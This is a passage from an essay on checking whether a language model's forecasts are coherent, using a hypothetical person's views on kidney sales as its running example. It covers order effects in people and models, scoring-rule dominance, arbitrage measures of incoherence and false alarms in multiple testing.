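Here the first position matters most, since the argument about dangerous work helps most there and the argument about the poor does the most damage, but other models may behave differently. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test that places one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items, with neutral filler in the other places. In one model the evidence had as much extra effect at the end as at the start, so comparing only those two positions would have shown no difference. This design also suits evenings with more arguments. Five arguments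 have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, but moving one argument through four positions takes only four accounts.

The six forecasts are consistent with one another because each is conditional on a different order of arguments. By the law of iterated expectations, the direct forecast must equal the average of the six, weighted by the probability of each order, so it must lie between 0.48 and 0.66. The model's direct answer of 0.60 meets this condition if Ana is about twice as likely to start with dangerous work as with either of the others.

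When the prompt describes the evening from beginning to end, changing the order in which Ana reads the arguments also changes their order in the text, so we can't tell which change the model is responding to. To separate them, we describe the same evening backwards, with times: at ten o'clock she read about the poor, before that about the waiting list, and at eight she had begun with dangerous work. If the forecast stays near 0.66, it follows the order of Ana's evening. If it falls towards 0.52, the figure for the reverse evening, it follows the order of the text, which would be the same kind of fault as sensitivity to the listing order.

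### Why the order of evidence cancels out

A reasoner who conditionalises ends at the same credence in whatever order she learns the same facts. Let K be the claim that people should be allowed to sell a kidney, and let D and R be two facts that Ana might learn. After learning D, her credence in anything is her old credence given D. When she then learns R, her credence in K becomes

P(K and R | D) / P(R | D) = P(K and R and D) / P(R and D).

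Swapping D and R on the right changes nothing, because "R and D" is the same statement as "D and R". *BaRe-Mem* (2026) proves the same property for a memory system that helps an AI agent learn which advisers to trust. The system stores its observations only as running sums, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

The size of each step can still depend on the order of the arguments. Suppose that either reading the statistics about deaths on the waiting list or hearing a nurse describe those deaths would move Ana from 0.30 to 0.40, but both together would move her only to 0.42, because they largely repeat each other. Whichever comes first moves her by 0.10, and the other moves her by 0.02. A tester who compared the steps would wrongly conclude that she overrates first impressions, even though her final credence is the same in either order.

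### When order may matter

Jeffrey's rule covers experiences that bring no new certainty, like the glimpse of cloth by candlelight. If an experience changes Ana's credence in a fact E to q, the rule sets her credence in K to

q × P(K | E) + (1 − q) × P(K | not E).

Let E be the claim that most donors recover fully. Ana's credence in E is 1/3, and her credence in K is 0.50 if E is true and 0.20 if it is false, so her credence in K today is 0.30. Hearing a surgeon's talk sets her credence in E to 0.80, and reading a sceptical article sets it to 0.20. If she hears the talk last, her credence in K ends at 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.44. If she reads the article last, it ends at 0.26. The earlier experience has no effect on her final credence because the rule replaces her credence in E outright.

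Whether that is reasonable depends on what counts as the same experience. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed describing an experience by how much it multiplies a person's odds, instead of by the credence it leaves her with. Ana's odds on E start at 1 to 2. On the figures above, hearing the talk first would multiply them by 8, and reading the article first would halve them. If each changes her odds by the same factor when it comes second, her odds end at 2 to 1 in both orders, and her credence in K ends at 0.40. Order then matters only if the earlier experience changes how strongly the later one affects her, as when the talk makes her read the article more critically.

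The order can also be evidence. If a friend chose what Ana should read and put the argument about the poor first, Ana learns which argument the friend thinks is strongest. If Ana chose for herself, the order is evidence of what worries her most. A forecaster should use this information, so some of the gap of 0.15 between leading arguments may be rational. To remove this part, we state in every account that Ana shuffled three cards to decide the order, and ask again. If the gap shrinks to 0.09, then 0.06 came from what the order revealed, and the remaining 0.09 is the model's prediction of how the order itself would affect her.

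### People's judgments do depend on order

A forecast that people's judgments will depend on order can be accurate, because experiments have found such effects. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) studied how professional philosophers and others judge pairs of moral cases. In the best-known pair, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone either switches it to a side track, where it kills one, or pushes one person in front of it. The sequel, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees to rate such cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 among those who saw it first and 4.2 among those who saw the other case first. Respondents rated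 switching and pushing the same 24 per cent of the time when switching came first and 45 per cent when it came second.

A forecaster who gave the same figure for both groups would be wrong about at least one. The effect was no smaller among philosophers, including those who claimed expertise on these cases or a stable opinion about them. Encouraging people to reflect didn't reduce it either, though "reflection" here meant a forced 15-second delay and about twice the usual time (a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case). These results support an order effect on what Ana says tonight, but they are much weaker evidence that the effect would last decades.

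Order may also affect the principles that people adopt. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel's own account of the first study, reports that philosophers were asked, after judging the cases, whether killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. Of those who had seen switching first, 62 per cent said it was worse, against 46 per cent of those who had seen pushing first. Schwitzgebel thinks the order influenced how some of them judged the cases, and that they then picked a principle to fit. The 2015 study did not find this effect again (59 against 62 per cent), although the two questionnaires differed in several ways. If the effect is real, a first impression can still influence Ana's principles after she has forgotten the evening that produced it.

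### Order effects in language models

Language models show order effects even when they aren't simulating a person. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide legal cases that had split real appeal judges. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the verdict in 11 to 58 per cent of trials. Deciding by coin toss would change the verdict half the time, so at the upper end of that range the content of the arguments can have had little stable influence. The cases were deliberately hard, and kidney sales are a similarly hard question.

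A model can be sensitive to order in one respect and steady in another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gave models each item 33 times, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times with the order reversed. In 83 per cent of item-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same, and putting an option first raised its share of answers by only 2.1 percentage points. But in another part of the study, GPT-5-mini's answers shifted by up to 23.3 points with the order. An average over models can therefore hide one that is too sensitive to order for a tester to use. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats showing each pair of options in both orders as standard practice, and notes that researchers have not settled whether order effects are larger in models than in people.

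Training can make a model less sensitive to order without improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), swapping two options reversed a model's verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous moral dilemmas. After the model was trained on moral arguments that it scored itself, this fell to 6.6 per cent, but it also accepted a user's framing of a situation more often, in 7.5 per cent of cases, up from 5.2. Reasoning before answering seems to reduce sensitivity to order more generally. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) placed false evidence before or after the correct evidence and found that the order generally affected reasoning models less than other models.

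Part of an order effect can come from stopping early. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) gave models the same medical findings in different orders, and between 29 and 53 per cent of final outcomes changed. But some models had submitted a diagnosis before seeing everything, so they hadn't all judged the same evidence. Among the runs that reached the same point with the same findings, 6 to 21 per cent still ended differently, excluding one model that rarely got that far. The models' probabilities at that point were close, so small differences were enough to change a diagnosis later. A simulated Ana who makes up her mind at half past eight and closes the laptop will show the same effect, so the accounts should say that she hears all three arguments, and a tester should check that she does.

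One possible cause of order effects is that models discount their earlier beliefs. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models kept on their initial leanings after seeing a proposed answer to a question. On arithmetic questions, a model's initial log-odds (the logarithm of the odds it gave one answer over another) kept 0.20 to 0.65 of their weight, whereas Bayes' rule would keep all of it. If the same discount applies at every step, the order of arguments will affect the forecast. For example, a model with even odds and a weight of 0.5 might see two arguments that push the log-odds by +1 and −1. With the favourable argument first, the log-odds go to 1 and then to 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5, a probability of 0.38. With the unfavourable one first, they end at +0.5, a probability of 0.62. At a weight of 1, both orders end at a probability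 of 0.50.

This mechanism favours the last argument, the opposite of the pattern in Ana's six forecasts. Both patterns occur in practice. In the test that moved one piece of evidence among ten, four models gave it more weight when it came first. In one of them, Qwen3 without its thinking mode, the effect was 0.69 decibels, which would move a belief from 0.50 to 0.54 (ten decibels multiply the odds by ten). Further training on weighing evidence reduced the effect to 0.18 decibels, and another model ended with a slight preference for later positions. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) revealed the same observations in several orders to a language model and to a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown curve. Only the Gaussian process ended in the same state every time, so the evidence itself cannot explain why the language model's final state varied.

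An order effect at depth 1 should shrink by depth 3, because over decades Ana will meet all three arguments many times. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) offers some evidence of this from simulated debates, in which a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent argued in all six speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the early rounds leaned toward whichever party spoke first, but by the closing remarks it made little difference who had opened. The debate may not have caused this, since Jang and colleagues' simulated citizens reached much the same group result without seeing one another's contributions. If a model predicts a gap of 0.15 both for tonight's answer and for the one after decades, we should suspect that it is reacting to the text, although equal gaps don't violate the law of iterated expectations.

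### Where reflection starts and where it stops

If the order of arguments can change which principles Ana ends up with, more reflection might remove the difference or preserve it. Philosophers call the goal of such reflection reflective equilibrium, in which a person has adjusted her judgments about cases and her general principles to each other until neither needs to change. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned this into a formal model that a computer can run. A simulated agent starts with a set of commitments and chooses the theory that best combines simplicity and agreement with those commitments. It then revises the commitments to fit the theory better without moving too far from the initial ones, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes.

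Andreas Freivogel used the model to study whether agents who start with different commitments end up agreeing. They agreed more at the end than at the beginning, though not completely. For Ana, this suggests that further thought would narrow the gap between her views after an evening that began with dangerous work and after one that began with the poor, but might not close it. This is weak evidence, because the agents work with small sets of sentences, never learn anything new, and stay close to their first commitments partly because the model is designed to favor this.

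### When no order is the right one

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there may be no single fact about what someone would value after ideal reflection. He is criticising the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of her would value it. People do not have a fixed list of goals in their heads, so we can't hold Ana's values constant, give her full information and see what follows. Her values are supposed to be the result of the reflection. Even if she eventually reads every book and has every experience, that result may depend on the order. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist can reasonably wonder whether reading it would teach her something or corrupt her, and on the view he criticises, there is no independent truth about value to settle the question.

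Letting Ana choose how to reflect may not solve the problem, because she may be undecided about that too, and she could choose badly. Letting her idealised self choose is circular, and almost any process can produce a self that approves of it. Someone who has come to value only paperclips, for example, will endorse whatever made her that way. Carlsmith allows that different processes may largely converge, or at least lead to some of the same conclusions, since hardly any version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks. Where they differ, he suggests treating idealised selves as advisers and deciding for oneself how much authority they have.

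If Ana is already sure that nobody should profit from another person's desperation, assuming that reflection converges could lead her to give up that conviction because of what she happened to read first. The assumption makes more sense for someone with no settled views, who gains by following reflection if it converges and loses nothing if it doesn't, since no outcome is then better than another.

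This changes what a forecast of 0.60 can mean. If Ana would actually hear the arguments in one particular order and the model doesn't know which, 0.60 is an ordinary probability. If the question is what she would endorse after full reflection, with no order specified, some of the spread comes from the question itself, and a better forecaster couldn't remove it. "Spread" is Yudkowsky's term for an extrapolation that comes out unpredictable or random. When no order is specified, someone who has to use the forecast can do one of three things.

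Averaging forecasts over listing orders is right, because any difference between them is an error. It also has a guaranteed benefit, since the average Brier score of several forecasts of the same event exceeds the score of their average by exactly their variance. For six listings with the figures in the table, the variance would be 0.0240/6 = 0.004, so averaging would lower the Brier score by that much whatever Ana went on to say. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) recommends the same remedy when a model has to read unordered evidence in sequence. On 3,059 factual questions, averaging over orders improved the log score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the answer, by 0.104 per token for one model and 0.010 for another. That corresponds to raising each token's probability by about 11 and 1 per cent. For the hearing order, averaging needs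 a weight for each order. Equal weights give 0.58, but if reflection has no natural order, they are the tester's choice and give no information about Ana.

Reporting the spread avoids that choice. A forecast of "between 0.48 and 0.66, lowest when the argument about the poor comes first" is less convenient than a single figure of 0.60, but it lets the reader see which assumption matters. The report should also give the range that noise alone would produce, which is about 0.05 for six averages of 25 answers.

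The most cautious option is to act on a forecast only if it holds in every order. Suppose we treat Ana as a future supporter of kidney sales only if the forecast probability of a yes is above 0.50. Five of the six orders pass, but one gives 0.48, so we would hold back. If the model gave a probability of 0.93 to 0.97 in every order that she would accept unpaid donation to strangers, we could act on that. The rule is sensitive to noise because it depends on the lowest figure. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, the lowest of six will fall about 0.13 below the true figure on average, even if order has no effect. Even as an average of 25 answers, 0.48 is only one standard error below 0.50. The rule also becomes stricter with every order we add, so someone who wanted to block a conclusion could keep adding orders until one failed. We should therefore fix the list of orders before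 seeing any forecasts, and leave out those that Ana would call manipulative.

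## What a failed test proves

Suppose two listings of the same facts about Ana give average forecasts of 0.60 and 0.72 that she would say yes after decades of reflection. The two should be equal, because the best possible use of those facts would give a single forecast. They are 0.12 apart, so at least one of them differs from that best forecast by 0.06 or more.

A failed test shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. Fluri and colleagues imagine a model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup and a smaller chance of surviving the group stage. Either figure could be the wrong one. The gap between two forecasts also puts no upper limit on their error. If the right figure for Ana is 0.66, the forecasts of 0.60 and 0.72 are each wrong by 0.06, but if it is 0.20, they are wrong by 0.40 and 0.52.

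Occasionally we can tell which of two conflicting predictions is wrong. In one master-level chess position, the engine Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move. Once Black had played it, Leela put the chance at zero. The move had allowed White to checkmate, so the earlier evaluation was wrong, as anyone can confirm from the board. We can't check predictions about Ana this way, because nobody can observe her answer at depth 3.

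A test that combines more answers reveals less about each of them, because they can share the gap.

| Test | Figures that should agree | Answers used | At least one answer is wrong by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two listings | 0.60 and 0.72 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Yes and not yes | 0.60 + 0.50 and 1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Split over one argument | 0.60 and 0.56 | 4 | 0.017 |
| Chain of depths | 0.60 and 0.487 | 6 | 0.036 |

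The third row is the earlier split over dangerous work, with a 0.4 chance that Ana accepts the argument and forecasts of 0.80 if she does and 0.40 if she doesn't. Lowering the direct forecast by e and raising the other three answers by e closes a gap of 2.4e. The change to the direct forecast closes e, the changes to the two conditional forecasts together close another e, and the change to the chance that she accepts the argument closes 0.4e, because accepting it raises the forecast by 0.40. An error of 0.04/2.4, or about 0.017, in each answer is therefore enough to produce a gap of 0.04.

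The drift test also gave 0.60 and 0.72, but its second figure was a mean over 40 simulated evenings. The gap may therefore also come from the model writing too many evenings that go well for kidney sales, even if its forecast after each one was right.

### Forecasts that lose in every outcome

We can show that an incoherent set of forecasts is flawed without knowing the right figures. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent set, some coherent set scores better under squared error however things turn out. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended this to every continuous proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Absolute error, unlike squared error, is not proper, because someone who thinks an event has a probability of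 0.60 expects an error of 0.48 if she reports 0.60 but 0.47 if she reports 0.65.

Suppose the model gives 0.60 to Ana saying yes and 0.50 to her not saying yes. The nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45.

| Ana's answer | Squared errors of 0.60 and 0.50 | Squared errors of 0.55 and 0.45 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.005 |
| Not yes | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.005 |

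The gain is the same in both rows because of Pythagoras' theorem. Plotted as points on a graph, the coherent pairs of forecasts form the straight line between the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The shortest path from (0.60, 0.50) to that line meets it at a right angle, at (0.55, 0.45). The squared distance from (0.60, 0.50) to either outcome is therefore the squared distance to the line plus the squared distance from there to the outcome. Moving to the line removes the first part, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, whatever Ana says. Predd and colleagues' general proof uses a broader family of distances, one for each scoring rule, in place of squared distance.

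The guaranteed gain of 0.005 is small. A better-informed forecaster who gave 0.65 and 0.35 would gain a further 0.16 if Ana said yes, but would lose 0.24 if she did not. The guaranteed gain also shrinks with the square of the inconsistency, so it is only 0.00005 for two forecasts that add up to 1.01 instead of 1.10.

The guarantee covers the sum of the two errors, not each error separately. If Ana says yes, correcting 0.60 to 0.55 makes that forecast worse, but the other forecast improves by slightly more. Someone who uses only the probability of a yes therefore gets no guarantee. The theorem also doesn't ensure that the corrected probability is close to the right one. Even if the right probability of a yes is 0.20, the only coherent pairs that beat the original whether Ana says yes or no put it between about 0.547 and 0.552.

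The larger the violation, the more penalty a forecaster could avoid by correcting it. Predd and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster assigns 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a wider event that includes it. For Ana, the narrower event might be a yes both after a year and after decades, and the wider one a yes after decades. Changing both forecasts to 0.75 would lower the total penalty by at least 0.08, and by 0.48 if only the wider event happened. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) derives the theorem under weaker conditions, without requiring the total penalty to be the sum of a separate penalty for each forecast.

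Correcting incoherent numbers doesn't fix the process that produced them. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, large violations of negation fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent of cases. But large violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, and those of Bayes' rule did not improve.

### The profit a bettor could guarantee

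The earlier weather forecaster was certain to lose 20 cents on a pair of rain tickets. If she never changed her prices, a bettor could buy any number of pairs, so her total loss would have no limit and could not measure how incoherent she was. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* solves this with a market maker, a dealer whose prices move as people trade. A bettor who moves a price from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee this way.

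For Ana, the prices are 0.60 for yes and 0.50 for not yes. The bettor moves them to 0.5505 and 0.4495. If she says yes, he loses 0.0861 on the first and gains 0.0962 on the second. If she does not, he gains 0.1166 and loses 0.1065. He makes about 0.010 either way, or one cent if the market maker has put up a euro. For any event with forecast p whose negation has forecast q, the guaranteed profit is

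−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

This is the certain gain from the dominance theorem, with the logarithm in place of squared error. A set of forecasts fails if the profit is 0.01 or more. This limit was chosen to match the profit from forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 for an event and its negation, so Ana's pair only just fails.

The paper's other measure, called frequentist, compares the model with an honest but imprecise forecaster. For each question, this imaginary forecaster runs a perfect simulation of the world 400 times and reports how often the event happened. Its forecasts would scatter a little around the true probabilities, so they would rarely fit together exactly. For negation, the measure is

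|p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. A pair fails above 0.129, which the imaginary forecaster would exceed only about one time in a hundred.

| Forecasts for yes and not yes | Certain gain in squared error | Arbitrage (limit 0.01) | Frequentist (limit 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 and 0.59 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.128 |
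| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.057 | 0.303 |

The totals of the last two pairs each differ from 1 by 0.10, so squared error treats the pairs alike. But a forecaster who gives 0.89 to yes and 0.01 to not yes has implied two different odds for yes, 8 to 1 and 99 to 1. Both of the paper's measures penalise this pair more heavily than the other, and the arbitrage measure does so most. The heavier penalty is useful if a later decision depends on near-certainty, and less useful if forecasts of 0.89 and 0.99 would lead to the same action.

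Ana's split over dangerous work passes both tests, with an arbitrage profit of 0.0016 and a frequentist value of 0.064. If the implied figure stays at 0.56, the split fails the frequentist test once the direct forecast reaches 0.64 and the arbitrage test once it reaches about 0.66. The frequentist test is stricter because it treats the forecast for evenings when she accepts the argument as if it rested on all 400 simulated runs, though only four in ten would include such an evening. With o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, 47 per cent of splits of this kind failed the arbitrage test and 69 per cent failed the frequentist test, on questions from forecasting websites. A failure rate therefore means little unless the tester also states the measure and its limit.

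### How much one test rules out

We learn more from a failure if a careless forecaster could easily have passed. Suppose someone picks the four probabilities in a split at random, each anywhere from 0 to 1. The last three imply a value for the direct forecast. To satisfy conservation of expected evidence within 0.05, the direct forecast has to fall in a window 0.10 wide around that value, which happens about one time in ten. Splitting the same direct forecast over three unrelated arguments makes the test much harder, because only about one random set in 700 would pass all three.

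Unlike random answers, a real model's answers to related questions tend to be close together, and close answers pass easily. A model that picked its four answers at random between 0.50 and 0.70 would pass nearly half the time. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* notes that, in the extreme case, a model that answers 0.50 to everything passes the tests of negation, rewording and expected evidence.

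We can estimate how much a test rules out for a particular model by shuffling its answers. Suppose we have splits for 200 pairs of a person and a claim. We combine each direct forecast with the other three answers from a randomly chosen split, then count how many of the mixed sets pass. If 45 per cent of the mixed sets and 50 per cent of the genuine ones pass, the model is barely more coherent than its answering habits would make it anyway. If 10 per cent of the mixed sets and 90 per cent of the genuine ones pass, its answers to the four questions depend on one another. A failure is much more informative in the second case, because it is an exception to a pattern we have reason to trust.

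### Why Ana's predicted credence drifts

Forecasts can be coherent and still have Ana's credence rise from 0.30 today to an average of 0.55. We need to know what causes that rise before we blame anyone for it.

When a person's present credences and her possible later ones violate Pettigrew's reflection principle, they are irrational together, but the violation doesn't show which are at fault. For the drug-taker, the fault is in the later credence. Pettigrew finds another case harder, in which someone's evidence permits two different credences, and she tends to the more extreme one after a stressful day and the milder one after a night's sleep, without learning anything in between. Each credence is reasonable on its own, so any fault must lie in the move from one to the other. He has no firm view on whether that move is faulty.

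A result related to the dominance theorem applies here too. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization*, a blog post about an argument by the philosopher Robbie Williams, gives the example of someone whose credence is 0.5 now and will be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 after an experiment. Williams concludes that 0.5 is irrational, because a credence of 0.3 would be closer to all three. The post challenges the assumption that she should want to be close to her later credences. She would have a reason to if she expected them to be more accurate, but the drug-taker has no such expectation, so this argument also depends on whether the process can be trusted.

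Once we rule out the harmless case in which the model knows facts that Ana lacks, three explanations for a failed test remain. Ana may not have finished thinking about what she already knows. The process that changes her view may not be learning, as when she gives in to friends who keep pressing her. Or the model may be biased, so that its own opinion or any long text shifts its answers.

Another query helps tell these apart. We collect the reasons that moved Ana in the simulated branches and put them on one page, without the friends, the late hour or the story. We ask the model what today's Ana would think immediately after reading that page, then repeat the question with a page about gardening. The figures below are hypothetical.

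| Source of the drift | Credence after the page of reasons | Credence after the gardening page | What the drift counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking not yet done | 0.52 | 0.30 | Today's 0.30, as a guide to where her own reasons lead |
| A process that is not learning | 0.32 | 0.30 | The later credence, as something to defer to |
| A biased forecaster | 0.52 | 0.48 | The model's predictions about her |

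The gardening page can't be used to detect a forecaster that reacts only to reasons it agrees with, because that forecaster's answers would look like those in the first row. We therefore give the same two pages to a second model with the opposite opinion on kidney sales. If the second model's forecast for Ana stays at 0.30, at least one model is wrong about how she would respond, and the best way to find out which is to compare both with real readers at depth 1. A failure can also have more than one cause, since an evening may include both a good argument and an overbearing friend.

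Telling the model to be open-minded is a poor substitute for these checks. In He et al.'s regressions, the average slope was 0.082 when the prompt told models to stick to their prior beliefs, 0.072 when it told them to challenge those beliefs, and 0.075 when it did neither. These differences are well within the margin of error. When models reasoned alone, the average slope was higher on contested opinions from a debating forum (0.103) than on forecasts of events (0.037), and questions about kidney sales are much more like the contested opinions.

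### Limits and false alarms

A size limit, such as a profit of 0.01, identifies gaps too large to tolerate, while a significance test identifies gaps too large to be noise. We need both. With 10,000 branches, a drift of 0.005 would be statistically significant but make no practical difference. With a single answer to each question, noise alone can push a gap over the size limit. If answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, a forecaster that is coherent on average will fail the negation limit nearly half the time.

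The 0.129 limit doesn't solve this, because its 400 imaginary runs were chosen to set how strict the test is, not to estimate how noisy any real model is. Fluri and colleagues measured the effect of noise by asking identical questions four times, and found that it accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations on reworded questions.

A model's failure rate also depends on the limit chosen. When Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored chess boards, Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2 per cent of boards, by more than 0.1 for 6.1 per cent, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09 per cent. A tester who picks the limit after seeing the results can make the failure rate high or low, so it is better to set the limit beforehand or report the rates for several limits.

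False alarms accumulate as the number of tests grows. Suppose we run four tests on each of 20 claims, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Even if the model is coherent, we should expect four failures among the 80 tests, and there is a 98 per cent chance of at least one. Counting a result as a failure only if its p-value is below 0.05/80, or about 0.0006, brings the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent. But a gap must then exceed 3.42 standard errors instead of 1.96 to count as a failure, and detecting a drift of 0.05 takes about 290 branches per claim instead of 125.

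A less strict choice is to tolerate a few false alarms among the failures we report. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the 80 p-values from smallest to largest, where each p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model is coherent. We find the last p-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/80, and report it together with every smaller one. If the tenth-smallest is 0.006 and no later one qualifies, we report ten failures, since 10 × 0.05/80 = 0.00625. On average, no more than 5 per cent of the reported failures should be false.

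If we only want to know whether the model is incoherent, we can count the failures. Twelve or more failures among 80 independent tests would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. That many would show that the model is incoherent, but not which of the failures are real. As in the regression, we should treat each claim as one unit, because tests that share an opening forecast tend to fail together.

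He and colleagues ran regressions on 108 combinations of six models, three prompts, two ways of reasoning and three kinds of question. About five should have been significant by chance, and 65 were. The overall finding is therefore safe, but individual results could still be due to chance. Only 15 of the 54 combinations in which a model debated a copy of itself were significant, and none of those 15 involved forecasts of events.

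Searching for the worst case creates a similar problem. Fluri and colleagues looked for positions on which Leela contradicted itself, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters the most promising boards. Violations above 0.5 occurred in 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of those boards, compared with 0.05 per cent of random ones. Leela ran without randomness, so each violation was a real error, although the higher rate doesn't apply to ordinary play. With a noisy language model, the search also finds violations that are due to chance. If we split Ana's forecast over 200 arguments and asked each question once, the largest gap would be nearly 0.4 on average, even for a forecaster that is coherent apart from noise. We should therefore ask all four questions again for the worst argument and judge it only by the new answers.

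## What a passed test leaves open

Suppose a model passes every coherence test. Its forecasts for Ana don't drift as her simulated evenings proceed, its forecasts for different depths of reflection agree, and reordering the facts about her doesn't change them. We then know that its forecasts are consistent with each other. But a forecaster that knows nothing about Ana can also pass, and two forecasters can both pass while disagreeing almost completely about which views she will end up with.

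### Forecasters that know nothing about Ana

A model that outputs 0.50 for every question passes seven of the ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. It fails the other three, which require adding or multiplying probabilities. For example, if Ana has a 0.50 chance of saying yes after a year, and then a 0.50 chance of still saying yes after decades, her chance of saying yes both times is 0.25, but the model outputs 0.50.

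This fault is easy to repair. A forecaster that treats each of Ana's answers as a separate toss of a fair coin assigns a probability of 0.25 here. It passes all ten checks and would pass any added later, because coin tosses obey the laws of probability. Its forecasts never drift, since nothing Ana reads affects the next toss.

Another forecaster copies Ana's present credence, giving her a 0.30 chance of a yes at every depth, whatever happens in the simulated branches. It looks better informed than the coin-tosser because its forecasts differ from one person to the next. It also passes the movement test, since its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both zero. But we could learn just as much by asking Ana today.

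A third forecaster uses its own credence as its prediction for everyone. If its credence that kidney sales should be allowed is 0.90, it gives Ana a 0.90 chance of endorsing them after reflection, and it gives the same chance to a nun who campaigns against the trade. The drift test for a pull toward the forecaster's own view detects no drift, because every forecast starts at that view.

A forecaster can be coherent and calibrated without being able to tell which people will say yes. Suppose that 40 per cent of people would say yes after decades of reflection, and a forecaster gives everyone a 0.40 chance of doing so. Its forecasts are coherent, and they are calibrated because 40 per cent of the people given that chance do say yes. But its average Brier score would be 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by giving everyone 0.50.

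A tester can detect these forecasters by changing something that should affect the forecast. If we replace Ana's description with the nun's and the forecast stays at 0.40, it doesn't depend on the description. If one branch ends with Ana persuaded and another with her firmly opposed, and the forecast is 0.30 after both, it doesn't depend on what happened that evening. Neither result breaks a law of probability. A forecaster can be coherent while treating a person's description and the events of one evening as irrelevant to the distant future, and we reject such a forecaster because we think they are relevant.

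### Two forecasters that agree about the evening

Changing the inputs doesn't help us choose between forecasters that respond sensibly to Ana's evening and disagree only about what comes after it. Suppose two forecasters both give her a 0.35 chance of saying yes after an evening with the best arguments. The high forecaster predicts that almost everyone who reflects for decades will accept a regulated market in kidneys, while the low forecaster predicts that almost everyone will reject one, however attractive the case for it seemed at first.

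| Question about Ana | High forecaster | Low forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Yes after the evening? | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| If yes after the evening, yes after decades? | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| If no after the evening, yes after decades? | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Yes after decades? | 0.885 | 0.135 |

Both final figures follow from the law of iterated expectations. The high forecaster's is 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.85 = 0.885, and the low forecaster's is 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.135. Both forecasters are therefore coherent, even though their final figures differ by 0.75.

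The two forecasters get identical results on the drift tests. If Ana says yes after the evening, the high forecast rises from 0.885 to 0.95 and the low one from 0.135 to 0.20, a rise of 0.065 in both cases. If she says no, both fall by 0.035. The rise and the fall cancel when weighted by their probabilities, since 0.35 × 0.065 = 0.65 × 0.035. Both forecasters also have the same expected movement and expected reduction in uncertainty.

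This happens because the weights in the average add up to 1. If we add the same amount to the forecast for every possible evening, the average changes by that amount, and the forecasts still agree. We could add anything from −0.10 to +0.80 to the low forecaster's figures before one of them left the range from 0 to 1. The forecaster would still be coherent, with a final forecast anywhere between 0.035 and 0.935, and its forecasts would respond to Ana's evening in the same way.

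Observing real evenings doesn't help us choose between the two forecasters. Suppose we give 10,000 people like Ana an evening with the arguments, and 3,500 say yes. Both forecasters get the same Brier score. Data change the odds between two hypotheses only if the data are more probable under one than the other. The forecasters agreed on the probability of every possible result, so the experiment shouldn't change how plausible we find one relative to the other.

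Following people for a year would separate forecasters that disagree about that year. But however long we wait, we can construct forecasters that agree on everything up to that point and disagree about what Ana would endorse after decades of reflection. To prefer one of them, we need an assumption about how later reflection resembles earlier reflection, and the laws of probability don't supply one.

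### The same gap in reinforcement learning

Engineers who train AI systems by trial and error have run into this problem. A system in training estimates the value of each situation, which is the total reward it can expect from there on. These estimates should satisfy the Bellman equation:

value now = expected reward from the next step + γ × expected value after that step,

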